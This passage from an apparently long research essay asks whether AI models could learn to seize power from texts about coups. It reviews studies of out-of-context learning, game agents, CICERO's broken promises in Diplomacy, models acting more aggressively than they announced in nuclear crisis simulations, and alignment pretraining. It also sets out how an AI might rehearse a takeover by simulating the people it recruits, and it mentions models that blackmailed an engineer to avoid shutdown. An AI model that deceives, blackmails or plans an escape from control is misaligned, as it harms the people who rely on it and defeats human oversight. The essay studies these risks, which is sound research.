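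The accounts also don't come from the environment that an AI would face. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies imitation when the environment has changed since the expert's demonstrations, but its guarantees rely on data from both the old environment and the new one, and nobody has records of an AI takeover to use as the new data.

However, narratives often include reasons for people's actions, which most demonstrations used to train robots lack. If a driver's recording included the remark "I braked because someone stepped into the road", a learner would have less reason to conclude that the light on the dashboard caused the braking. Stated reasons can be mistaken or dishonest, as they sometimes are in plotters' memoirs, but they still suggest possible causes to check.

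Text also contains many descriptions of deliberate experiments. Lampinen and colleagues point out that data from an experiment are still experimental when someone reads about them instead of running the experiment. Coups make poor experiments, since plotters change many things at once and rarely get to repeat the attempt. Scientific papers and accounts of debugging are much better examples of changing one thing and checking the result. A model could learn how to investigate from those, and use accounts of power grabs mainly for ideas about what to investigate.

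## Can language models act on what they have only read?

The theorems about imitation don't show how well an actual language model turns text into action. To use something it has read, a model has to recall it in a situation that may not mention it, work out what it implies there, and then do that even when it would more readily do something else. Researchers have tested these steps mainly with invented chatbots, school mathematics and games. Much of the best-known evidence comes from models built between 2023 and 2025, and some of it no longer holds for newer models.

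### Using a fact that is missing from the prompt

Modern models can easily follow an instruction in the prompt, but it is harder for them to act on a fact that appeared only in their training documents. Researchers call this ability out-of-context learning or out-of-context reasoning. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) tested it with seven fictional chatbots, including Pangolin, which answered every question in German. The researchers trained models on descriptions of the chatbots, with no examples of their answers, and then asked the models to reply as each chatbot would. To reply correctly as Pangolin, a model had to answer an English question in German without writing out any reasoning first.

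When the researchers trained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on 300 identical copies of each description, it scored at most 6% across the seven tasks. It had scored 2% before this training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", it scored 17%. If varied wording also matters more than repetition for histories, a model is more likely to be able to use the lessons of a famous coup, which hundreds of writers have described in their own words, than those of an obscure one with a single account.

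Recalling a description was much easier than acting on it. Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions almost perfectly, but they improved less at following them. Combining documents was harder still. In one test, one set of documents stated that a company called Latent had released an assistant called Pangolin, and another stated that Pangolin answered in German. The prompt mentioned only Latent's assistant, so the model had to combine the two facts to answer in German. The best model scored 9%. Models also learned facts in only one direction. Training on a sentence that gave a man's name and then described him as the mayor of a town in 2014 did not make a model more likely to give his name when asked who had been mayor.

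The most relevant experiment for the no-rehearsal argument combined reading with practice. Berglund and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to write film reviews as Pangolin. The reward was

reward = positivity of the review (0 to 1) + 10 if the review is in German

Nothing in the prompt mentioned German. Models that had never read about Pangolin wrote increasingly positive reviews, reached a reward of 0.94 and never discovered the bonus. After 500 training steps, models that had read the descriptions answered in German 88% of the time and had an average reward of 9.16. The documents led them to try German, which they would rarely have done by chance, and the reward reinforced it. The trained models also tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot.

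These results are now mainly of historical interest. They came from early models that had not been trained to follow instructions, whereas today's chatbots usually reason in writing before they answer, so they can state a remembered fact and then apply it. Later work also found that models could combine far more scattered evidence. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained models on distances between an unnamed city and other cities, and the models could then identify the city as Paris.

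The Pangolin experiment is limited, regardless of the models' age, because GPT-3 could already write German and the description only had to bring out that skill. Reading that "the plotters won over the garrison" might also prompt a model to try persuasion, but it would not make the model more persuasive.

### Worked procedures in the training text

Other kinds of text do show how to do something. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, traced which training documents had helped two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, to answer 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics problems each. The direct method would be to remove a document, retrain the model and see what changed. That is far too expensive to do for millions of documents, so they estimated the effect with a formula:

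influence of document x ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

θ stands for the model's parameters, f for the log-probability it gives to its answer, and L(x, θ) for its prediction error on the document. H measures how steeply the total training error curves around the current parameters. Read from right to left, the formula starts with the direction in which the document pushes the parameters, adjusts it for how easily they move, and converts the result into a change in the answer's probability.

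The researchers ranked five million documents in this way. For factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For mathematics problems, the answer almost never appeared there, even when it existed elsewhere in the sample. The influential documents for these problems tended to show a method, such as a formula or code for calculating a slope, and a document that helped with one slope problem usually helped with others. The models seemed to have learned a procedure from many examples instead of looking up answers.

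This is good evidence that reading can produce know-how, at least for tasks that consist of writing. But the problems were simple, the researchers chose problem types that the models already solved at least 80% of the time, and they found transfer only within a single type. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) trained models on sequences generated by simple algorithms and found that particular kinds of sequence improved particular reasoning skills. Those sequences contain no human know-how, so the result suggests that some of the benefit comes from the structure of the data rather than its subject.

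A page of worked algebra contains every step a model needs to write when it solves a similar problem. Accounts of power grabs rarely contain the steps themselves, except where they reproduce writing used in the attempt, such as a manipulative letter.

### Playing from a manual

Games allow a more direct test, because researchers can give a player written advice and see whether it plays better. An early system described in *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (2014) played a free version of the strategy game Civilization II using the game's official 2,083-sentence manual. It learned from the results of play which sentences applied to which situations, and it beat the built-in opponent more often with the manual than without it. However, it still ran 500 simulated continuations of the game at every step, so the manual made simulation more efficient but did not replace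 it.

*SPRING* (2023) used GPT-4 to play Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. The game has 22 achievements, some of which depend on earlier ones. The system received the text of the paper that introduced Crafter and, before each action, answered a series of questions about its situation. It scored 27.3% without any training on the game, more than earlier agents trained with reinforcement learning. The score gives more weight to occasional success at many achievements than to reliable success at a few, so it is not the share of the game that the system completed.

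How much of this came from reading is less clear. *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024) lists scores of 3.4% for GPT-4 alone, 8.3% for a system that alternated reasoning with actions, and 12.8% for one that also reflected on its mistakes. SPRING differed from these in how it organised its reasoning as well as in what it read. *AgentKit* (2024) reports that SPRING did worse with GPT-4-turbo, a newer and cheaper model. Adding explicit planning, reflection and learning during play raised the reward by 80%, back to about the original level.

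The Crafter paper was also an incomplete manual. It leaves out quantities a player needs, such as how many stones it takes to build a furnace, as *SmartPlay* (2023) points out. A player can find the number by trying with more and more stones, and a failed attempt does little harm. A history of a coup also leaves out quantities, such as how many units were enough, but a plotter would risk more by finding them through trial and error.

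Advice can also hurt performance when the rules have changed. In *Mars* (2024), GPT-4 correctly answered 81% of 72 multiple-choice questions about the game Crafter. The researchers then altered the game so that some of this knowledge was wrong. In one type of altered world, an agent given a summary of the normal rules did worse than one without it, perhaps because the summary made it harder for the agent to accept what it was seeing.

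### Stating a rule and then breaking it

A model may know the right action and still not take it, which researchers call the knowing-doing gap. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) described this gap in a set of six games. The hardest was NetHack, in which the player descends through more than 50 levels of a dungeon that is different in every game, and death is permanent. When asked, models correctly said that eating rotten food in NetHack could be fatal, but GPT-4o often died from eating it during play. Models also left the dungeon soon after starting, which ends the game, although they could explain in a separate conversation that this was a terrible move. Some overate and died despite a warning in the prompt.

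The researchers described these failures but did not report how often each one happened. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.57% progress in the game.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured the gap in a much simpler game. The player faces several buttons, each paying a random reward around its own fixed average, and has 50 presses to collect as much as possible. Pressing only the button that has paid best so far is tempting, but an untried one may be better. A well-known rule called UCB (upper confidence bound) deals with this by adding a bonus for uncertainty. In a common version,

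value of a button = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of presses and n is the number of times the player has pressed that button. After 20 presses, a button that has averaged 0.5 over ten presses has a value of about 1.27. One that paid 0.3 on its only press has a value of about 2.75, so the rule recommends trying it again.

Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma 2, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, to write out the rule, calculate the values and act on them. Its reasoning identified the right button 87% of the time. Yet even with the right answer in front of it, it chose the best-looking button among those it had already tried 58% of the time, and the right one only 21% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives the first figure as 64%.)

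The gap between knowing and acting is unusually clear in this experiment, because the model had just written down the correct calculation and no information was hidden from it. A plotter would show the same gap if he wrote that he must sound out more officers and then went back to the same three friends.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train smaller versions of Gemma, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, on the rewards from their own play. Both models lost less reward afterwards. Training increased the share of ten buttons that the 2-billion model tried from about 40% to about half, and an extra reward for pressing untried buttons raised it to 70%. In noughts and crosses, training raised the same model's average result against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win and −1 a loss. The model also went from losing nearly every game against a strong search program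 to drawing.

The 27-billion-parameter model did not receive this training, so the improvement and the 87% figure come from different models. The training made the small models play better, but the experiment does not show how much of the larger model's gap it would have closed.

### How models play in 2026

The best newer systems get much further in NetHack, but how much further depends heavily on what they are given. All the scores in the table use BALROG's measure, which is based on the dungeon depth and experience level a player reached. The score is the share of human players at that point who went on to win.

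| Study and system | What it could use | NetHack score |
|---|---|---|
| Paglieri and colleagues (2024), o1-preview | Text descriptions and the last 16 observations | 1.57% on average |
| Cupiał and colleagues (2026), 14 models | Basic commands, with a record of the map | 0.69% on average |
| Cupiał and colleagues (2026), 14 models | 78 ready-made skills, with a record of the map | 1.98% on average |
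| Fox and colleagues (2026), coding agent | Programming tools and a complete log of its play | 25.7% in the best single run |
| Fox and colleagues (2026), coding agent | The same, with up to five tries at one dungeon | 40.8% in the best try |

The two studies from 2026 are *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues) and *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues). The averages in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* include small models as well as GPT-5, so they understate what the strongest models can do. The last two rows report the best result instead of an average, which makes them look better next to the others. In the last row the agent also returned to the same dungeon, so it could remember where things were. Still, its best run of 25.7% is well above the previous published best of 20.6%. This score doesn't mean that the agent had a 25.7% chance of winning, since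 a human who had got that far would probably have played on more skilfully. NetHack remains hard enough that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook with an exercise on BALROG, warns students that neither they nor their agents should expect a high score.

NetHack scores don't directly measure the gap between knowing and doing. An agent may die because it ignored a rule it could state, but it may also have misread the map or not known the rule. To measure the gap, researchers have to test what a model knows and what it does in the same situation.

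A board game called Earthborne Rangers comes closer to that. The research organisation Epoch AI chose it because it is obscure, so models are unlikely to have learned it in training. The models receive the rulebook and can score up to 21 objectives in a session that takes an experienced person two to four hours. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (Epoch AI, July 2026) reported that leading models did not improve over as many as 30 sessions. A guide containing all the advice one experienced player could think of added only 2 to 3.5 objectives to their scores, leaving them far below the expert's 20.

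The errors resembled those in Schmied's button game. Models could choose from 32 basic types of card deck, but kept returning to the same few when they should have been exploring others. They also lost cards by taking risks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards per round this way, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play.

This picture was out of date within three months. Epoch first wrote a more specific, step-by-step guide, which helped the models more. Then, Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the benchmark's regularly updated page, reports that the release of GPT-6 Astra in September raised the average performance of leading models above that of the median human, and occasionally to that of the best. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored five more objectives in one setting with ten sessions than with two, and other leading models gained two or three. The human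 comparison rests on only 13 people, whom the benchmark's creators recruited through their own networks.

Astra also found a very strong use for one card that let it avoid much of the game's difficulty. The best human player had discovered this use, but earlier models had played the card without finding it. Epoch banned the card to measure broader skill. The discovery is relevant to power grabs because the rulebook described the card but presumably did not include this way of using it.

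### What closed the gap

Some of these studies changed one thing at a time, which makes it possible to say what helped.

Larger models were better at acting on what they had read, but they still made some mistakes. In Berglund and colleagues' experiment, larger GPT-3 models followed the chatbot descriptions more often than smaller ones after the same training. In the button game, the smallest Gemma model tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in its history, even if that action earned low rewards. The largest Gemma model mostly avoided this but still explored too little.

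Longer reasoning also helped. When Schmied and colleagues raised the smallest model's limit from 256 to 512 tokens per move during reinforcement learning, it played as well as the trained model with 9 billion parameters. When they trained the smallest model without written reasoning, it only just matched how well it had played with reasoning before the training.

Cupiał and colleagues' study shows the effect of tools most clearly, because they tested the same models with and without ready-made skills. Each skill was a short program for something like exploring a level, fighting or escaping. Across the 14 models, skills nearly tripled average progress in NetHack. With skills, GPT-5 reached the fourth level of the dungeon in 84% of games, compared with 3% when it had to choose every basic command. The language model still decided what to do, but people who knew NetHack had written the programs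 that did it, so they supplied part of the missing know-how. Skills also made practice more productive. Over the same number of training updates, two small models gained an average of 7.2 times as much depth with skills as with basic commands, although each decision could also cover many more moves.

Access to a complete record of past play made a similar difference. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how Claude Opus 4.7 worked out a new rule in a puzzle game without instructions, then drifted back to rules it had made up. Fox and colleagues gave coding agents a log of everything they had done and let them search it with programs. These agents scored 15.7 to 21 percentage points higher on those puzzle games than the same agents without the log, and up to 2.2 times as high in NetHack. With the log, Claude Fable 5 reached 97.4% on the public puzzles, counting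 the better of two attempts at each. Some apparent failures to act on knowledge may therefore have been failures to retain it over thousands of moves.

Practice with feedback helped in the button game and, by October 2026, in Earthborne Rangers, but copying also worked. Schmied and colleagues trained the smallest model to copy 32,000 complete games by a player that followed the UCB rule. The model then played about as well as the rule itself, without any practice. This result agrees with the theory that copying from records can be enough when they show every decision by a consistent expert in the same environment. The records contained 1.6 million decisions, in a game with only ten possible actions.

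In another test, the 27-billion-parameter model had to try every button once before choosing freely, and it came close to the best possible play. It could use information well but did not seek it out. A model that had only read histories would face the same difficulty if it had to discover which officers were loyal.

These comparisons cannot explain why GPT-6 Astra did so much better than earlier models. A new commercial model usually differs from its predecessor in size, training data, reasoning and practice at once, and companies do not publish enough to separate the effects of these differences. In July, Epoch thought that companies could probably improve play in such games through focused training but that they had not made it a priority. If some have since trained their models on similar games, part of the improvement comes from that practice.

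### From games to power grabs

Current models can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game from text and play it competently, so they can do more than talk about what they have read. This weakens the no-rehearsal argument. But when the same model was tested with and without help, the largest measured improvements came from programs written by experienced players, a searchable record of the model's own moves, or feedback. An AI attempting a takeover could keep such a record, but nobody has written and tested such programs for a takeover, and the AI would have to get its feedback from the attempt itself.

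Games are a weak comparison because they have fixed rules and quick feedback. Rotten food is dangerous in every game of NetHack, and a player who eats it finds out within a few turns. An officer who seems friendly to one plotter may report the next, who may not learn of it until arrests begin weeks later. Even then, it may be impossible to tell which of many conversations gave the plot away. A government can also change the rules by replacing a commander or tightening access to a building. Success in games therefore probably overstates how well a model would turn reading into political action.

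NetHack may also understate how well models can act on what they have read about seizing power. The game punishes small mistakes in moving around a map, which has little to do with politics. Much of a power grab consists of conversation, where models have far more relevant text to learn from, so a model that plays NetHack badly might still be good at persuading a board of directors. Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and betray alliances, tests persuasion more directly, though its rules are also fixed.

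## How do models play simulated struggles for power?

In Diplomacy, seven players command the armies and fleets of the great powers on a map of Europe. A player wins by controlling 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. Each player starts with only three or four units, so it is hard to get far without help. Every turn, the players negotiate privately, then write their orders and reveal them all at once. A unit can stay in place, move, or support another unit's move, even if that unit belongs to another player. Players can break their promises, and only one can win outright.

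Many games end in a draw, so researchers often use a score that also rewards players who come close:

score = (player's centres)² ÷ sum of every player's (centres)²

If three players remain with 17, 10 and 7 centres, they score about 66%, 23% and 11%. Seven equally good players would each average 14.3%.

Websites hold records of more than a hundred thousand games between people, and a program can also practise against copies of itself. Researchers can therefore train an agent on the records, through self-play or with both, and compare the results.

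### What records and practice each taught

In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to imitate human play from more than 150,000 games, then improved a second version through self-play. Both versions beat the best-known rule-based programs. "No press" means players cannot send messages, so they can signal their intentions only through their moves.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues at Meta, 2021) describes DORA, an agent that learned only by playing against itself, without any human games. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, it beat top human players, with an average score of 78% over 26 games after a correction for luck. Self-play alone was enough for strong play in this version, as it had been for AlphaZero at Go.

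Practice alone was less successful in the seven-player game. One DORA playing against six copies of SearchBot, an agent that had learned from human games, averaged 11.0%, somewhat below an equal share. One SearchBot against six DORAs averaged only 1.1%. Even two DORAs trained separately from different random starting points did poorly against each other, scoring 7.5% and 3.2%.

The likely reason is that allies need shared expectations. Support in Diplomacy works only if it exactly matches the move it supports. Suppose France and Germany want to attack a third country together. France could attack with German support, or Germany with French support. Either plan works if both expect it, but if each expects the other to lead, nobody attacks. Different groups of players can settle on different habits, and an outsider who has mastered one group's habits will fail in a group that follows others.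 A two-player contest doesn't have this problem because neither player has an ally.

Bakhtin and colleagues trained another agent, which learned the missing habits from human records. It started from human games and, while practising, considered only moves drawn from its model of human play. It scored 36.3% among six SearchBots but only 3.2% among six DORAs, so what it had learned from people helped only among players who behaved like people.

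Practice can also erase what an agent learned from records. To prevent this, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, penalised strategies that strayed too far from human play:

value of a strategy = expected score − λ × distance from human play

The distance compares the probability that the strategy gives each move with the probability that a model imitating human players would give it. The larger λ is, the more the agent plays like the people in the records and the less it pursues its own score. The new agent, Diplodocus, modeled the other players as having a range of λ values, and usually used a very small value itself. In effect, it looked for the best reply to players who act like humans and seldom make terrible mistakes.

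The researchers tested several agents in games against a mixed group of other programs.

| What the agent learned from | Agent | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Human games only | SL | 6% |
| Human games, plus looking one turn ahead | HedgeBot | 14% |
| Self-play only | DORA | 13% |
| Human games, then unrestricted self-play | DNVI | 15% |
| Human games, then self-play limited to human-like moves | DNVI-NPU | 20% |
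| Human games, with self-play kept close to them throughout | Diplodocus | 28–29% |

SL used an older network, which probably explains part of its low score. DORA, DNVI and Diplodocus shared a network design, so comparing them is fairer. Starting from human games added only two percentage points when the agent's play could later diverge from them, but the score roughly doubled when its play had to stay close to them.

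The results were similar against people. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, each game had one agent and six people. The two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26%, while DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd of the 43 players with at least five games. DORA was therefore close to an average player, even though it had never seen a human game. Diplodocus played at expert level, but the margins of error were too wide to show that it was better than the best people.

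These results are several years old, but they still separate the two sources of skill better than most newer tests. An agent learned from the records what other players would probably do, and learned from practice how to take advantage of that. However, the records listed every order in thousands of complete games, whereas accounts of coups leave out most of the decisions.

### Learning to negotiate from 13 million messages

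*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, added negotiation in 2022. Their system, CICERO, learned from 125,261 human games, 40,408 of which included conversations, totalling almost 13 million messages. A 2.7-billion-parameter language model learned to write similar messages. A separate planner, trained through self-play that stayed close to human behaviour, chose the moves and gave the language model a plan to discuss.

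The plan improved the messages. Experts judged messages for 126 situations in the game and rated 37% as notably good by the standard of an average player. They rated 21% that highly when the language model had neither the plan nor the state of the board and could only continue the conversation.

CICERO then played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who did not know that one of the players was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top tenth of participants who played more than one game.

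Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, analysed the messages from two dozen more games between CICERO and people, and concluded that it won through better strategy and had difficulty with deception and persuasion. It did sometimes deceive people. Meta had described its dialogue as largely honest, but the survey *AI Deception* (2023) collects cases in which CICERO made a promise it never meant to keep, broke agreements, and invented a girlfriend to explain an absence caused by a technical fault.

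CICERO is a useful check on Hinton's idea that models learn manipulation from examples. It was trained on millions of messages from people trying to win one another's trust, often dishonestly, and it learned to sound like them without becoming especially persuasive. But its language model was very small by today's standards, and its designers steered it towards honesty, so the result is weak evidence of what a larger model could learn from the same messages.

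### General language models at the same game

Recent chatbots can play Diplomacy with no special training. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) checked whether models such as GPT-4o and o1 could handle the basic game, with passive opponents and no negotiation, then tested them in games with two to five active agents. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) tested models in the full seven-player game, with three rounds of negotiation in each turn. Each model it compared played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model.

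Larger models generally played Diplomacy better. Between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid, even though the prompt listed every legal move. Smaller models were also too passive. Mistral-Small, for example, ordered its units to hold 59% of the time. The researchers suspected that the training data contained little about Diplomacy strategy, so they rewrote the prompt to demand attacks and explain why holding wastes a turn. The share of holds fell to 24%. Devstral-Small, playing France, won nine games out of ten with the new prompt, up from three.

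A few paragraphs of advice thus made up for much of what Devstral-Small had failed to learn or use. The model might have already learned the advice and needed prompting to use it, or it might never have learned it. Either way, people who understood the game identified the mistake and wrote the correction.

These results are hard to apply to people because the opponents were models. In a separate experiment, Duffy and colleagues had a player whom everyone distrusted try to win over six copies of Mistral-Small. Lies and apologies worked better than reasoned argument or appeals to fairness. A fake administrator's command changed the copies' attitudes more than twice as much as the best ordinary method, but few people would obey a message like that. A model that practised against such opponents might learn to manipulate other models without getting any better at persuading a general.

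### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had models act as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, six for each pair of models and one for each model against itself. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and privately chose what it would really do. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides chose at the same time, and occasionally a random accident made an action more severe than the model had intended.

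Against the other models, Claude won eight of its twelve games, GPT-5.2 six and Gemini four. The ranking depended heavily on whether the scenario had a deadline. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of its six games with one. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of its eight games with one. Only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

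The models were trained on the same books in both conditions, so the books cannot explain the reversal. Payne suspects that training on human ratings gave GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint, which gave way when a deadline made defeat certain. He acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. If he is right, GPT-5.2 lost the earlier games because of this preference, even though it could reason well about strategy.

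Claude's deception was more systematic. At low levels of conflict, its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, which built trust. At the middle levels, 70% of the time it acted more aggressively than it had announced. Opponents had a record of this pattern but did not adapt. In one game, Gemini observed that GPT-5.2's empty threats might conceal a real attack, but it still predicted another empty threat and lost. This resembles the knowing-doing gap in single-player games.

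Much of the models' reasoning resembled Cold War strategic theory. They wrote about climbing an escalation ladder, an idea from the strategist Herman Kahn, and about the advantages of seeming irrational, which the economist Thomas Schelling had analysed. Payne thinks these abilities probably come from training on human language and strategic writing, but his study cannot show this. The prompts mentioned an "action rung" and "escalation control", and described one of the leaders as unpredictable. Some models also wrote about exploiting a "madman" image, the usual name for a strategy associated with Richard Nixon. If that word came from their training, they had at least connected a historical idea to their own position. However, Gemini, which relied on unpredictability most, won the fewest games.

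The models departed from history in their use of nuclear weapons. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Payne suggests that the models may lack human fear, or may have absorbed Cold War writing that treated tactical weapons as usable. In the second case, they would have learned more from what strategists wrote than from what leaders did. He also warns that the historical record may make restraint look more reliable than it is, a form of selection bias, since every crisis between great powers so far has ended without nuclear use.

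To find out how much texts on strategic theory influenced the models' play, researchers could train similar models with and without those texts and have them play the same games. People would also need to play, because the study only shows which model did best against other models under scoring rules that Payne designed.

*Digital Player* (2025) tests a wider range of decisions in CivSim, which is based on a game like Civilization. Players develop a country as well as fight and negotiate. GPT-3.5 played the full game with different amounts of guidance. One version used a single basic prompt, and another divided each decision into smaller tasks. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three small open models also played separate mini-games of negotiation and deception. These models are now very old, so the design is more useful than the scores. Testing negotiation separately lets researchers tell whether a model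 lost because it managed its country badly or because it misjudged another player.

### Turning records into practice

Diplodocus and CICERO both simulated the people they played against. A language model might similarly rehearse a plan to seize power by playing the parts of the people involved. This would give it a kind of practice that nobody else could see, which would undermine premises 3 and 4 of the no-rehearsal argument.

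An early study, *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024), asked GPT-4 to predict how actions would change the state of simple text games. It found GPT-4 impressive but too unreliable to replace a hand-written simulator.

Researchers have since trained models specifically for this. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) simulates computer environments, including the replies of a command line or an online service. It cites earlier work in which extra training made simulations much more accurate, although the improvement depended on how complex the environment was and how many kinds of behaviour the training covered. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) introduced DreamGym, in which a model invents tasks for an agent and reasons about the effects of each action the agent takes. Agents that practised in DreamGym improved both there and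 in real environments.

Model-generated practice can therefore teach usable skills, at least for tasks on a computer. Software suits this method because a program usually responds to the same command in the same way, and developers can collect as many real responses as they need. They could not collect that much data on how a particular general would respond to an invitation to join a coup.

A simulation can also look accurate and still mislead. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) points out that researchers often score text simulators on how closely their wording matches the real outcome, but a close match doesn't guarantee that an agent would make the same decision after reading the simulated version. For example, "the officer agreed to come" and "the officer refused to come" differ by only one word but could lead an agent to different decisions.

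Small errors about individuals can become large errors about a plan. Suppose a plan needs five people to cooperate, and each decides independently. If the simulation gives each person a 0.9 chance of cooperating, the plan's simulated chance of success is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If the true chance for each person is 0.6, the plan's real chance is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Running the simulation a million times would only estimate the 59% more precisely, because every run would use the same incorrect 0.9.

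The simulation can be right on average and still cause this error. For example, ten possible recruits might each cooperate with probability 0.6, while the simulation gives five of them 0.9 and the other five 0.3. The simulation's average is exactly right, but a planner that trusts the simulation will choose the five with the high scores. If the plan needs all five to cooperate, the planner will expect to succeed 59% of the time and actually succeed about 8% of the time. The more options a planner can compare, the more likely it is to pick one that the simulation overrates.

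People may not decide independently, either. If all five would follow the same rumour, they might all cooperate 60% of the time and all refuse otherwise, so the plan would succeed 60% of the time. A simulation could be right about each person's chance of cooperating and still be wrong about the group. This matters especially for coups if Singh is right that officers watch one another.

Asking real people would soon reveal the error. Of ten people approached, about six would agree instead of the nine the simulation had predicted, and any of the others could report the plan. CICERO avoided this problem because it had records of thousands of earlier players in the same game, and because players who refused an alliance could not have CICERO arrested.

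None of these simulations tested whether a model can predict what particular people will do when cooperation carries a serious personal risk, or whether rehearsing with simulated people makes a plan more likely to work with the real ones. Researchers could begin with a harmless case, such as a proposal that needs the support of five colleagues. One group of models would only read about the colleagues, while another would also rehearse the conversations. The researchers would then compare each model's predictions with the colleagues' real answers and check which group won the support of all five more often.

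## Do stories of AI uprisings teach models a method or a role?

A novel about an AI uprising could teach a model a method for taking and keeping power, which would weaken the no-rehearsal argument. It could also teach a role, meaning a disposition to behave as AIs do in stories. If AIs in stories usually resist shutdown and turn on their makers, a model might come to expect that behaviour of AIs, including itself. That could make a takeover attempt more likely without improving its chance of success.

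Most of the research is about the role. An AI's behaviour is misaligned when it conflicts with what its developers intended, and "self-fulfilling misalignment" is the idea that text predicting such behaviour helps to cause it.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) reports the first controlled test of this idea in pretraining. The researchers compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens, and varied only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, including fictional villains such as HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The filter flagged about 9% of the data, which they replaced with more of the remaining text.

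Two further models were trained on the ordinary text plus machine-written documents, which made up about 1% of the total. In these documents, an AI faced a high-stakes decision. The AI chose the misaligned action in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's.

The researchers then asked 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and two possible actions. In one question, based on *AI 2027*, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly serve the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, to see whether any effect would spread to these questions.

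The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last column gives the results when the prompt included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI in the training data | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions | Matching questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
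| Misaligned choices added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Misaligned choices added only near the end | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Aligned choices added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% only brought the model to chance level. The same documents had no effect on the held-out questions, and after post-training that model chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct in post-training.

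However, when the researchers added misaligned documents only in roughly the last tenth of training, the effect spread to the held-out questions and partly survived post-training. The documents describing aligned choices had a large effect whenever the researchers added them.

These questions measure what a model chooses, not what it can do. A model can pick the answer about a secretly loyal successor without knowing how to build one. Tice and colleagues say that their tests reflect "propensities rather than execution". Their design also gives some reason to think the documents taught a role rather than a method. Both sets of documents covered similar situations and explained why the AI had avoided the other option, so both contained information about misbehaviour, yet they pushed the models' choices in opposite directions.

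The researchers tested general ability after post-training on seven benchmarks, which covered skills such as factual knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. The ordinary model averaged 49%, and the models trained on text about misaligned choices averaged between 46% and 49%. None of the benchmarks tested strategy or persuasion, so the models could have learned something about taking power that these scores don't measure.

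It is also hard to say how much fiction contributed to the results, because the synthetic documents included research papers, news articles and lectures as well as science fiction and film plots. In a side experiment, Tice and colleagues tried long stories about admirable AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. The stories reduced misaligned choices much less than the more direct documents did. This may be because much of a story is scenery and plot, or because the direct documents resembled the test questions. If scenery and plot also dilute stories about villains, a novel may not teach a model even a role very well, but the experiment did not include stories about villains.

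The models were small, and the researchers had the resources for only one training run per condition. They also post-trained the models without reinforcement learning, which AI companies now use heavily.

### Did science fiction teach Claude to blackmail?

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that in a fictional scenario, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The models found the compromising information in emails that the researchers had written. Hinton attributed this kind of behaviour to what a model had learned from the internet.

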